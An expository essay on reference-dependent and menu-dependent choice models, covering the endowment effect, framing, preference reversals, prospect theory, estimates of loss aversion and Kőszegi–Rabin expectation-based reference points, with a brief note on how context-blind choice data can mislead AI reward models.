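# Reference-dependent and menu-dependent choice models as descriptions of stable preferences

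## Preferences as dispositions to choose in a context

In reference-dependent and menu-dependent choice models, a person's choice depends on more than the options' own properties. In a reference-dependent model, the person judges each result as a gain or a loss from some starting point, such as what they already own. In a menu-dependent model, the appeal of one option depends on the other options available. Economists and psychologists built these models because they repeatedly found in experiments that people chose differently between the same things in different circumstances, which a theory of one fixed ranking cannot explain.

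Suppose someone owns a coffee mug and will not sell it for 5 dollars, but would not have paid 5 dollars for it if she had not owned it. She seems to value the mug at both more and less than 5 dollars, and people disagree about what she prefers, if anything. Perhaps she has no preference between the mug and the money, and only reacts to how the choice is presented. Or perhaps she has a real but slightly complicated preference, a stable tendency to keep whichever of the two she has. If so, a model of her behaviour could describe what she prefers and not just list her mistakes.

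In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs to half the students in a class. The owners' median selling price was more than twice the other students' median buying price, so it is realistic to suppose that an owner who refuses to sell at some price would not have bought the mug at that price. But owners and buyers were different people, and nobody in the mug markets named both prices. The claim that an owner would not have bought is about a situation she never faced, and any account of her preference has to make sense of such claims.

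### Choice functions and the ranking behind them

A menu is the set of options available in one choice. A choice function c gives the single option c(A) that a person would pick from each menu A, including menus the person never meets. Economists usually require a choice function to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the preference between two options should not depend on what else is on the menu. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, state formally that if A is part of a larger menu B, and c(B) is in A, then c(A) = c(B), so removing options the person would not have picked does not change the choice.

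The standard result is that a choice function satisfies IIA if and only if there is one ranking of the options such that she always picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. To prove this for a finite set of options, let x rank above y when she picks x from {x, y}. Suppose this ranking had a cycle, with x above y, y above z and z above x. She has to pick something from {x, y, z}. Suppose she picks x (the argument is the same for the others). By IIA, she also picks x from {x, z}, which contradicts z above x. So the ranking has no cycles. IIA also implies that whatever she picks from a larger menu wins each pairwise comparison with the other options on it, so she always picks the highest-ranked option. Conversely, if she always picks the highest-ranked option, removing lower-ranked options doesn't change her choice, so IIA holds.

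A utility function assigns a number to each option in such a ranking, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options. Any numbers that preserve the order will work, so utility in this sense does not measure pleasure, and "she maximizes utility" means only that her choices fit a ranking.

No function of the menu alone can describe the mug owner's choices. Suppose a would-be buyer is first given a 5-dollar bill. (Otherwise she would be 5 dollars poorer than the owner throughout, a difference that standard theory treats as negligible for small sums.) She then faces the same menu as an owner, {mug, 5 dollars}, with the same possible end states. Yet the same person keeps the mug as an owner and the 5 dollars as a buyer.

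### Adding the frame

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, deal with this by giving the function a second input. A frame f is something the person can observe that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway, like the order of candidates on a ballot or the option a retailer has made the default. An extended choice function c(A, f) assigns one option to every pair of a menu and a frame. For the mug,

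c({mug, 5 dollars}, holding the mug) = mug
c({mug, 5 dollars}, holding the money) = 5 dollars

and the contradiction is gone, because the inputs differ.

One of their examples closely resembles the mug case. A person attaches a value u(x) to each option and a bonus β(x) to whichever option is the default. She keeps the default if its value plus its bonus is at least the value of everything else on the menu, and otherwise takes the option with the highest u. Suppose, for illustration, that the mug has u = 5, money has its face value, and the bonus is always 2. If she starts with the mug, she refuses any offer up to 7 dollars. If she starts with money, she buys the mug only for less than 3 dollars. The same rule therefore leads her to refuse both to sell the mug for 5 dollars and to buy it at that price.

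Within each frame, this person satisfies IIA. She has one ranking when she holds the mug and another when she holds the money. Some other context effects violate IIA even within a frame. Salant and Rubinstein also describe someone who has time to look at only n options, takes them in the order in which they catch her eye, and picks the best of those. Suppose n is 2, she notices x, then y, then z, and she likes z best and x least. From {x, y, z}, she compares x with y and picks y. Without x, she compares y with z and picks z, which violates IIA because y is still available and the frame has not changed. A function c(A, f) can describe this behavior too, since the menu is one of its inputs.

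What belongs in f is partly a matter of judgment. Salant and Rubinstein warn that some extra information is relevant to a rational choice and so does not count as a frame. In their example, a matchmaker chooses a man from the set A for a woman f, and a match with a different woman is a different outcome. Likewise, if parting with the mug would really hurt, then "giving up a mug" and "not getting a mug" are arguably different outcomes, and ownership is more than a frame. The broader term "context" leaves this open, because it covers anything besides the options' own properties that can change the choice. The difference hardly matters for describing the owner's behaviour, but it matters a good deal for saying what would be good for her.

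Without the context, a record of choices can be misleading or even uninformative about preferences. An observer who notes only menus and choices sees people sometimes take the mug and sometimes the 5 dollars, and will naturally call them indifferent. But an indifferent person would accept 6 dollars for the mug, and the owner in the example refuses it. Salant and Rubinstein imagine a shopper who picks the option whose value multiplied by its number of advertisements is highest. With enough advertising, the shopper can end up choosing any option, so a record without the advertising carries no information about value.

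AI developers run the same risk when they learn a reward from human choices. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that developers train on such choices to score an AI system's outputs or actions. A common assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal to the difference between their scores. If half the choosers in the data held the mug and half held the money, the odds are even and the two scores come out equal, which represents an indifference that none of these people has. Recording who held what would help, provided that choices are a stable function of menu and context.

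### A summary of choices, a mental state, or a disposition

There are at least three accounts of what a preference is, and they treat the mug owner differently.

On the behavioural account, a preference is just a pattern of choice. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs for re-describing behaviour. The standard objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. Francesco Guala, in *Preferences*, illustrates it with two men who both dine at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences. Behaviourists could add beliefs to the description, but beliefs are the sort of hidden psychological state they wanted to avoid. Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation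 of Decision Theory*, defends a behavioural interpretation against the received view that behaviourism fails, while Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out to rebut three strategies for rehabilitating the behavioural interpretation. The mug case raises another problem, because if only actual choices count, an owner who never gets the chance to buy has no preference in the buyer's position, and half of her function is missing.

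Mentalists hold that preferences are real states underlying behaviour. Dietrich and List compare these states to the electrons of physics. One attraction of this view is that people have preferences even where they have no choice to make, for instance between seasons. Another attraction concerns welfare. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who has a clear idea of what makes her happy but, through some fault or bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that makes her least happy. Her choices satisfy IIA and a single ranking represents them perfectly, but that ranking is the reverse of her real one. So even a flawless c(A, f) could be a poor guide to what is good for the person it describes.

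Guala's own view is that preferences are dispositions. He gives the scheme as

C [+ causal basis] → B

where C is the set of circumstances, B is the behaviour, and the brackets mark a mechanism that one need not know in order to use the scheme. Salt is soluble before anyone puts it in water, and a vase is fragile while it stands safely on a shelf. Preferences are "belief-dependent dispositions", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, so what the person believes goes into C. This handles Tony, who would go to Vesuvio if he thought it was open. It also handles the mug owner, who has a tendency to refuse to buy even if nobody ever puts her in that position.

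The mechanism can vary while the disposition stays the same. After a bout of food poisoning, Tony refuses pepperoni pizza once from a gut feeling, once because he remembers being ill, and once from habit. Guala also compares a car buyer with a hiring committee. The buyer ranks three cars on comfort, speed and price, and in each pair chooses the car that wins on two of the three. Some rankings lead the buyer to choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Three committee members who rank three candidates in the same pattern, and vote on them in pairs, produce the same cycle through a voting rule rather than a mental shortcut. Guala concludes that preferences need not be mental, although in human beings their basis is mostly psychological. Mentalists who call anything that plays the motivating role "mental" would describe the same facts in other words, and for human choosers the disagreement seems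 to matter little.

The dispositional account suits context effects because it puts the context in C, where a function can take it as input. Guala reads prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of choice around a reference point, in this way. But we can attribute to anyone a disposition to do whatever they did in the circumstances they were in. Such a disposition explains their behaviour as little as a "dormitive virtue" explains why opium puts people to sleep. Guala adds that a disposition must have some stable features to support useful generalizations.

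### Preferences that people construct when asked

A good deal of psychology suggests that the stable features may be missing. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often construct their preferences in the course of answering, and have no master list to read them from. His main evidence is the preference reversal. In a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these, in chips worth 25 cents:

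- an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24
- a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5

People chose a safer bet and a long shot about equally often when both were worth 9 chips on average. When asked for a minimum selling price, however, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had just chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with better incentives and controls for possible artifacts, but they still found the reversals. They remarked that the result seemed to suggest that no optimization principle of any sort lies behind even simple choices.

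I think it goes too far to say that constructing an answer means having no fixed answer to give. Someone who has not memorized 17 × 24 has to work it out each time, but still gets 408. A process that gave different results from the same inputs, or had more inputs than anyone could record, would undermine the description of preferences as a function.

The reversals look more regular than that. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman analyzed them in 1990, only 10% involved circular preferences. The other 90% arose because people ranked the bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them, most often because they overpriced the bet with a small chance of a large payoff.

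Slovic explains the gap between choosing and pricing by compatibility, meaning that an attribute gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. Prices are in dollars, so people give dollar payoffs more weight when pricing than when choosing. If this is right, reversals should become rarer when the prizes are cinema passes and dinners, and they fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals should also appear without any risk, when the options are delayed payments. Offered 1,600 dollars in a year and a half or 2,500 dollars in five years, people chose the earlier payment 74% of the time and put the higher price on the later one 75% of the time. The way of asking can therefore be an input to f that sets the weights on the attributes, and f then describes how people construct their preferences.

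How far this reply applies is an empirical question. Slovic lists time pressure, task complexity, framing, reference points and "numerous other contextual factors" among the influences on a constructed preference, and a function of all of them might exist even if no one could estimate it. Two later studies eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so the context may also have to include a person's past experience.

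### Three tests of a stable function

Calling c(A, f) a preference is therefore useful only if the function meets some conditions, three of which matter for the models that follow.

*It must rule something out.* A table with a separate entry for every menu and context fits any behaviour. Salant and Rubinstein similarly prove that if nobody observes the frames and the function has no further structure, some c(A, f) will reproduce any pattern of choices from menus. A model can violate IIA and still rule out some behaviour. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first discards any resort that another on the menu beats on both stars and price, and then picks from the rest by some more complicated rule. She might pick resort c over resort a, for example. When the menu also includes b, which has more stars than c and costs less, she discards c and picks a over b. This violates IIA, but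 under the procedure she can never pick c from a menu that contains b, so a single such choice would refute it. An observer can also infer from her switch from c to a which resort eliminated which, and so recover the parts of the procedure from her choices.

*It must predict choices in contexts it was not fitted on.* In the default rule above, a selling price of 7 and a buying price of 3 give a value of 5 and a bonus of 2. This doesn't yet test the rule, because two numbers were fitted to two observations. A test is possible with someone who holds neither the mug nor the money and chooses between them. No bonus applies to her, so she should take the mug over any sum below 5 dollars and the money above that, and her choices could contradict this prediction. One price alone would not have been enough to fit both numbers. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*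 (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 3,000 American adults in which the link between people's buying and selling prices was weaker than most readers would expect. The default rule can accommodate this, because a higher value raises both prices while a bigger bonus pushes them apart, and the two effects can cancel across a population. But the weak link does mean that a gap between groups of owners and buyers reveals little about any one person's pair of prices.

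A model that describes stable preferences must keep its parameters over time and across tasks. If the mug owner's bonus is 2 today and 0 next week, or is 2 for mugs but unrelated to her other choices, then the number summarizes an episode rather than a standing tendency. There is some reason to doubt that the parameters are this stable. In *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, Fehr and Kübler gave participants in a household survey either a towel or a notebook at random and let them swap at the end of the interview. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped. Only 32% did, but whether people swapped was unrelated to their loss aversion, the parameter economists most often use to explain why owners hold on to things.

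## Fitting gains and losses around a known reference point

Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed as an alternative to expected utility theory. In expected utility theory, a person values each outcome of a gamble by the total wealth it would leave her with, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. In prospect theory, she values outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, and the weights she puts on them differ from their probabilities. Given a menu A and a reference point, which is the context f here, the theory yields a choice, so it is a candidate for the stable function c(A, f).

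A pair of problems from 1979 suggests that total wealth alone does not explain people's choices. In one version, people imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. In the other, they imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both versions offer the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people took the sure amount when the options were described as gains, and most gambled when they were described as losses.

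### The value and weighting functions

Economists mostly use the formulas that Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted to a later experiment. If x is the outcome minus the reference point, its value is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains
v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Value is reference-dependent because only the distance from the reference point enters the formula, so the same final wealth can count as a gain for one person and a loss for another. The factor 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient λ, which makes a loss of 100 dollars worth −129 when a gain of 100 is worth only 58. The exponent 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, so an extra dollar matters less further from the reference point. A gain of 200 is worth 106, less than twice 58. For losses, diminishing sensitivity can make a gamble more attractive than a sure loss. A sure loss of 100 is worth −129, while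 an even chance of losing 200 or nothing is worth −119, before any adjustment to the probabilities.

That adjustment is the job of the weighting function,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 99% chance 0.91. When a gamble has several possible gains, Tversky and Kahneman apply w to the chance of doing at least so well. Suppose someone rolls a die, wins 2, 4 or 6 dollars if it shows that number, and pays the number shown if it is odd. Each win has a probability of 1/6. The weight on 6 dollars is w(1/6), or 0.24, but the weight on 4 dollars is w(1/3) − w(1/6), which is only 0.10. They adopted this cumulative version because under the 1979 formula a person could prefer one gamble to another that gave her at least as good a chance of reaching every amount.

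The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who compared gambles with lists of sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, and a 95% chance at $78. For losses, the median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for sure, and a 95% chance as bad as losing $84 for sure. So students sought risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided it when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. This whole pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students.

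These samples are small, but the patterns hold up in larger ones. Ruggeri et al. (2020) gave 17 of the 20 problems from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. In the pooled data, 94% of the problems replicated. Within individual countries, 247 of 304 possible effects were significant in the original direction, although 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

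According to IPS News' *The Science Behind Human Irrationality Just Passed a Huge Test* (2020), Ruggeri assembled the team after a controversial paper argued that the evidence for loss aversion was weaker than it seemed. The replication does little to settle that dispute. The six effects the team lists include the switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses, and the overweighting of small probabilities, but not loss aversion. In a choice among gains, λ plays no role, and in a choice among losses it multiplies every option equally, so neither kind of choice can be used to estimate it.

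### The mug at two prices

Tversky and Kahneman (1991) extended their theory to choices without risk, such as buying or selling a mug, by letting a person's preferences between bundles of goods depend on a reference bundle. In the simplest case, she values the gain or loss in each good separately and adds up the values. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, point out an odd consequence if only gains and losses count. Someone who gives up a little bread for wine at market prices will want to make exactly the same trade again once she is used to her new holdings, and will keep trading until she has no bread left.

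Economists now usually add consumption utility, the value of an outcome in itself, so that further trades lose their appeal as bread becomes scarce. In the version of the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, a person's utility from a bundle x with reference bundle r is

U(x | r) = u(x) + the sum over goods i of μ(uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(rᵢ))

where u(x) is total consumption utility, μ(z) = ηz for gains and μ(z) = ηλz for losses. This leaves out diminishing sensitivity. Munro and Sugden find that diminishing sensitivity to losses explains none of the known effects in riskless choice anyway, and that it can allow someone to prefer y to x, z to y and x to z when she holds the less preferred item each time.

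Take a mug worth 5 in consumption utility, with each dollar worth 1, and let η = 1 and λ = 2. A buyer's reference point is no mug and her current money. If she buys at price p, she gets 5 in consumption utility and 5η for the gain, and gives up p and a further ηλp for the loss. She buys if

5(1 + η) ≥ p(1 + ηλ), so p ≤ 5(1 + η)/(1 + ηλ) = 10/3 ≈ 3.33

For an owner, the mug is the loss and the money is the gain. She sells if

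p(1 + η) ≥ 5(1 + ηλ), so p ≥ 5(1 + ηλ)/(1 + η) = 15/2 = 7.50

One function with one λ therefore gives both prices, and at 5 dollars the same person will neither buy nor sell. Richard Thaler named this reluctance to part with one's possessions the endowment effect in 1980. His example was a Mr R, who had bought wine at about 5 dollars a bottle and refused to sell it back to his merchant for 100 a bottle, though he never paid more than 35. In the mug example, the selling price is 2.25 times the buying price. Horowitz and McConnell surveyed 50 studies in 2002 and found a median ratio of 2.6.

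The default rule, with its fixed bonus of 2, also makes the two prices differ, but its prices diverge from those under loss aversion as items become more expensive. For an item worth 50, the bonus rule gives prices of 52 and 48, while loss aversion gives 75 and 33.33.

A stricter test uses people who hold neither item and choose between a mug and a sum of money. Both options are gains for them, so they should switch from the mug to the money at 5 dollars. The selling price should then be 1.5 times their switching point, and their switching point 1.5 times the buying price. In Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's mug experiments, however, the choosers' valuations were only a little above the buyers' and well below the sellers'. One explanation is that people are loss-averse about mugs but hardly at all about the money they spend. If buyers weigh money spent no more heavily than money gained, the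 model has them pay up to 5 dollars, the same amount at which choosers switch. Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 version allows a different λ for each good, so it can fit this result, but it needs an extra parameter.

Fitting a separate λ for each good does not explain a result from Lunn and Lunn. They found that people who put a low value on the item when choosing asked for more relative to that value when selling, while those who put a high value on it offered less relative to that value when buying. If λ is fixed for each good, these ratios should not depend on how much someone likes the item.

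The model has had some success outside the laboratory. *Reference Dependence, Loss Aversion, and Brand Choice* fitted a version of the 1991 theory to scanner records of shoppers' purchases, with reference points on several brand attributes. This version predicted purchases better than a standard model without reference points, including in a later period not used for fitting, and the estimates showed significant loss aversion.

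### From choices to an estimate of λ

Buying and selling prices alone are not enough to estimate λ. In the mug model, η and λ affect the prices only through the ratio (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η), which is 1.5 in the example. Both η = 1, λ = 2 and η = 0.5, λ = 2.5 give this ratio, so no amount of price data could distinguish them. Most studies avoid the problem by leaving out consumption utility and reporting the whole ratio as λ. They would therefore report the mug owner's coefficient as 1.5, although her λ in the model is 2.

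The same ratio applies to her choices between gambles, so it can be tested across tasks. If her values are linear in gains and in losses and she doesn't distort probabilities, she should accept an even chance of winning x dollars or losing 10 dollars whenever x is at least 15.

Estimates usually come from gambles that mix gains with losses, like this one. Tversky and Kahneman found that the median student wanted a chance of winning $202 to accept an equal chance of losing $100. They also asked students what x would make an even chance of −$50 or x as attractive as an even chance of −$20 or $50. The median answer was $112, which means $62 more in gains to make up for $30 more in losses. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every amount except x, so that nobody could lose. The median student now wanted only $29 more in the higher amount to make up for $30 less in the lower one, as one would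 expect if the value function has a kink at zero and is nearly straight elsewhere.

The analyst next picks the shape of the curves. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that λ depends on the unit of money if the exponents for gains and losses differ. With exponents of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, for instance, switching from dollars to cents multiplies λ by 0.63 without any change in behaviour. Many researchers therefore use the same exponent for both. Tversky and Kahneman warn that once a formula is chosen, any test of the theory also tests that formula.

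People also contradict themselves, so the model must allow for error. In *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020), subjects answered five questions twice and gave the same answer 69% of the time. The paper uses the Bradley-Terry model with reference-dependent scores and a precision parameter for how closely choices follow the difference in value. An analyst can fit one λ to everyone, which hides the differences between people, or a separate λ to each person, which requires many choices from each. The paper's hierarchical model is a compromise that estimates each person's parameters but pulls them towards the group average, most strongly for people whose choices are erratic.

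The reference point is the hardest part because nobody records it. Munro and Sugden imagine a man who buys a newspaper every morning. As he walks up to the news-stand, his reference point could be what he owns, which does not include a paper, or what he is used to, which does. Going without a paper is a loss only if his reference point is what he is used to.

Assuming the wrong reference point biases the estimate of λ. Suppose someone values gains at face value and losses at twice that, so her conventional λ is 2. She receives 10 dollars for taking part in an experiment, and then considers an even chance of losing the 10 dollars or winning x more. If she already regards the money as hers, she accepts only when x is at least 20. If she still compares everything with what she had when she arrived, losing the 10 dollars doesn't count as a loss, and she accepts when x is at least 10. An analyst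 who assumes that she regards the money as hers will see that 10 is the lowest x she accepts and conclude that λ is 1, meaning she has no loss aversion.

### How large λ is on average

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest summary, covering 607 estimates from 150 articles published or circulated between 1992 and 2017. It finds a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This range excludes both 1 and the much-used 2.25. Most of the studies define λ without consumption utility, so their average corresponds to a λ of about 2.9 in the mug model with η = 1, which makes the mug owner less loss-averse than the typical subject.

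The narrow interval describes the mean, and individual estimates vary far more. In their 2021 working paper, Brown and colleagues report a median estimate of 1.69, and the study features they recorded explain only 14.4% of the variance between observations. Estimates were higher in field experiments than in laboratories, and in the general population than among university students. Unpublished papers gave estimates about 0.27 lower than published ones, which may indicate some publication bias, though the difference was not statistically significant. The method of analysis also matters. Walasek and colleagues (2018) fitted the same model to the raw data of 17 articles and got an average of only 1.31.

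The collection is limited as evidence about the mug for two reasons. Brown and colleagues left out studies that measured buying and selling prices without estimating λ, so the average comes largely from choices between gambles. About three quarters of the estimates also rest on the assumption that the reference point was zero, and few of the studies checked this against alternatives.

### Which reference point people use

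Baillon and colleagues estimated the reference point along with λ. They gave 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova 70 choices between gambles, with payoffs of up to a week's salary and a one-in-three chance of playing one choice for real. No one could lose money, but a person could still experience a small win as a loss if her reference point was higher.

"Searching for the Reference Point" compared six rules for how people choose a reference point when deciding between two gambles. Under the status quo rule, a person counts any winnings as a gain. Under MaxMin, her reference point is the better of the two gambles' worst outcomes, which is the amount she can be sure of getting. MinMax, the optimist's version, uses the lower of the two best outcomes. The other three rules use the most likely payoff, the gamble's expected value, or the gamble itself, in which case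 she compares each outcome with all the others the gamble might have produced.

Their example is a choice between an even chance of 100 or nothing and a gamble that pays 75 with a 25% chance and 25 otherwise. MaxMin gives a reference point of 25, and MinMax gives 75. If we leave out consumption utility, curvature and probability weighting for simplicity, someone with a reference point of 25 picks the safer gamble only if her λ is above 2. With a reference point of 0 or 75, she picks the riskier one whatever her λ is. So an analyst who sees her take the safer gamble can infer strong loss aversion under MaxMin, but needs another explanation under the other two rules.

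Baillon and colleagues' median estimates were that 30% of subjects used the status quo as their reference point, 30% used MaxMin, 20% the gamble itself, 10% MinMax, 6% the expected value and 1% the most likely payoff. The status quo and MaxMin remained the most common under several changes to the model, but other shares were less stable. When the researchers removed probability weighting from the rules that give each gamble its own reference point, the share using the gamble itself fell to 10% and the share using MaxMin rose to 44%.

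The estimated λ for the whole group was 2.34, close to estimates from other studies. Among the 107 people who could be assigned to one rule with at least 50% probability, the median λ ranged from 0.50 in the MinMax group to 2.44 in the expected value group. This could mean that optimists both aim high and care more about gains. But the rule and λ were estimated from the same 70 choices, so an error in one can show up as a difference in the other. Also, someone whose reference point is the status quo could not lose anything in this experiment, so her choices contain no information about her λ, and her estimate comes from the rest of the group.

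The common practice of setting the reference point at zero therefore looks right for a sizeable minority, but it is a poor assumption to apply to everyone, at least in choices between gambles. The study's results are harder to apply to mugs, for which "the amount she can be sure of getting" has no obvious counterpart.

### Whether loss aversion explains the prices

The consumer researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that losses do not generally weigh more than gains. They attributed much of the evidence for loss aversion to inertia. On this account, the mug owner keeps her mug because keeping it requires no action and she sees no good reason to act. Inertia could also lead someone to turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, because refusing changes nothing.

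This is a serious problem for experiments in which one option is to do nothing. It does not explain why the students wanted 62 dollars to make up for 30, because they were comparing two gambles and neither was the default. Nor does it explain why 29 dollars was enough when no loss was possible. But those were hypothetical choices by 25 people, and Gal and Rucker also point to small-stakes experiments in which loss aversion did not appear. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018), who regard loss aversion as widespread, agree that it is generally higher for larger stakes.

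If loss aversion produces both the mug prices and the caution about gambles, people with a higher λ in gambles should show a bigger gap between their selling and buying prices. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, using four paid surveys of 4,000 American adults. They used lottery tickets instead of mugs because λ might differ between money and mugs, which could hide the link. People asked more for the tickets than they would pay, but the gap had almost no relation to any of three measures of loss aversion in gambles. Correcting for measurement error did not change the result.

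By contrast, Dean and Ortoleva (2019) found a positive correlation among students, and Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2022) found one in a German sample of non-students, using a physical object. Chapman and colleagues found hints of a link among the 5–10% of their respondents who scored highest on a measure of intelligence, which might explain the student result but not obviously the German one. I would put more weight on Chapman and colleagues' finding because their samples are larger and more representative, and it counts against using one λ for both tasks.

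They also describe cautious utility, an alternative theory that needs no loss aversion. In this theory, a person is unsure how much money an item is worth to her and acts on the least favourable answer. If she thinks the mug is worth between 3.33 and 7.50, she will not pay more than 3.33 or sell for less than 7.50. Setting η = 1 and λ = 2 produces the same prices, so an observer could not tell from her mug prices which theory is true of her.

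In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler questioned whether the price gap reflects preferences. They suggested that people misunderstand how experimenters elicit prices, and perhaps fall back on the habit of asking high and bidding low. They used a procedure in which people do best by stating their true value, explained it with worked examples, gave people paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. The gap for mugs disappeared. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated the experiment in 2011 and again found no gap for mugs, but found a persistent one for lottery tickets. Misunderstanding may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

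A defender of loss aversion can accept the mug result too. After practising trades, an owner may think of the mug as something to exchange and a buyer may think of her money as something to spend, so neither feels a loss when they part with it. Without gain-loss utility, both prices in the model are 5 dollars and the gap disappears. This explanation is plausible, but a model that takes the reference point as given cannot predict when people will stop feeling these losses. An analyst who can choose the reference point after seeing the prices can explain either a gap or no gap.

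## Deriving the reference point from expectations

In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) assume that people compare what they get with what they recently expected to get, so the analyst no longer chooses the reference point. An employee who expected a salary of 60,000 dollars and receives 50,000 experiences a loss, even if she earned less before. Missing a concert disappoints someone who expected to attend but not someone who never expected to go, although neither has lost anything she owned.

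Most experiments that seem to show people comparing outcomes with the status quo also fit the assumption that people compare outcomes with their expectations, because people in these experiments usually expect to keep what they have. In markets, expectations can differ from the status quo. A shopkeeper expects to sell her stock, so a sale is no loss to her, but a failed sale is a loss of the money she expected. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that Plott and Zeiler's procedure removed the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs because owners no longer expected to keep them.

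### Comparing every outcome with every expectation

The utility function U(x | r) is the one behind the mug prices of 3.33 and 7.50. The difference lies in r. People are often unsure what will happen, so the reference point is now a whole probability distribution G. If F is the distribution of what the person will actually get, her expected utility is

U(F | G) = the sum over all x and r of F(x) × G(r) × U(x | r)

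The decision maker compares every possible outcome with every outcome she had expected, and weights each comparison by the product of the two probabilities. Suppose she expected an even chance of 0 or 100 dollars and gets 50. If gain-loss utility has a weight of η = 1 and losses count double (λ = 2), getting 50 is a gain worth 50 relative to 0 and a loss worth −100 relative to 100. Each comparison has a weight of one half, so her gain-loss utility is −25. In the older disappointment theory of David Bell, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, she compares the result only with the average outcome she expected, so 50 dollars would leave her neither pleased nor disappointed.

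Kőszegi and Rabin leave out prospect theory's distorted probabilities for simplicity, and accept that this will make some predictions wrong. Their model also requires the analyst to decide which goods count as separate. They imagine someone who enjoys two brands of orange juice but can barely tell them apart. She expected six ounces of one and can swap it for eight ounces of the other. If the brands are separate goods, losing the six ounces counts for 18 and gaining the eight counts for 16, so the model predicts she will refuse. In reality she would presumably accept, so the two juices should count as one good. Their rule is to treat goods as separate when people experience them as psychologically distinct, which leaves the analyst some room for judgment.

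### The mug when the buyer has expectations

Suppose the mug costs p, and the buyer expected to buy it at that price with probability q. If she buys, she is a mug up and p dollars down compared with the case in which she expected not to buy. If she doesn't buy, she is a mug down and p dollars up compared with the case in which she expected to. With the mug worth 5, η = 1 and λ = 2,

utility from buying = 5 − p + (1 − q)(5 − 2p)
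utility from not buying = q(p − 10)

She buys if the first is at least as large as the second, so

p ≤ 5(2 + q)/(3 − q)

She pays up to 3.33 for the mug if she was sure she would not buy it, and up to 7.50 if she was sure she would. If she thought the probability of buying was q = 0.5, she pays up to 5, because her aversion to losing the mug and her aversion to losing the money cancel out.

Ownership doesn't appear in this formula. An owner deciding whether to sell at p compares the same two outcomes, so the formula also gives her lowest selling price, with q as the probability she expected to keep the mug. An owner who was certain she would sell accepts any price above 3.33.

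The formula assumes that she expected the price she faces. If the price surprises her, what she expected to pay matters separately. Suppose she expected an even chance of getting the mug for free and otherwise going without. She will then pay an unexpected price of up to 4.17 dollars instead of 3.33, because going home without the mug has become partly a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect. A comparison effect can work against it. She will pay up to 6 dollars if she was sure of getting the mug for 3, but only up to 5 if she was sure of getting it for free, because the whole price is then a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin mention car dealers who promise a very low price and raise it once the customer is used to the idea of owning the car. This tactic relies on attachment, and can backfire if the new price seems too high compared with the old one.

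### Plans that a person would carry out

So far q could be anything. Kőszegi and Rabin restrict it by assuming that people correctly predict both their circumstances and their own behaviour. A person cannot expect to buy at 9 dollars if she knows that she would refuse when the time came. A plan that she would carry out if she expected to carry it out is a personal equilibrium. When she knows the menu in advance, F is a personal equilibrium if

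U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F) for every F′ on the menu

When she doesn't know which menu she will face, her plan specifies a choice from each possible menu, and her reference point combines the outcomes of all these choices.

Suppose she knows the mug's price is 6. She is willing to pay up to 7.50 if she expects to buy it, but only 3.33 if she expects not to, so she does whichever she expects. The same is true at every price between 3.33 and 7.50. There is also an equilibrium in which she buys with the probability that makes her indifferent, but it is unstable, because expecting to buy with a slightly higher probability would make her buy for certain.

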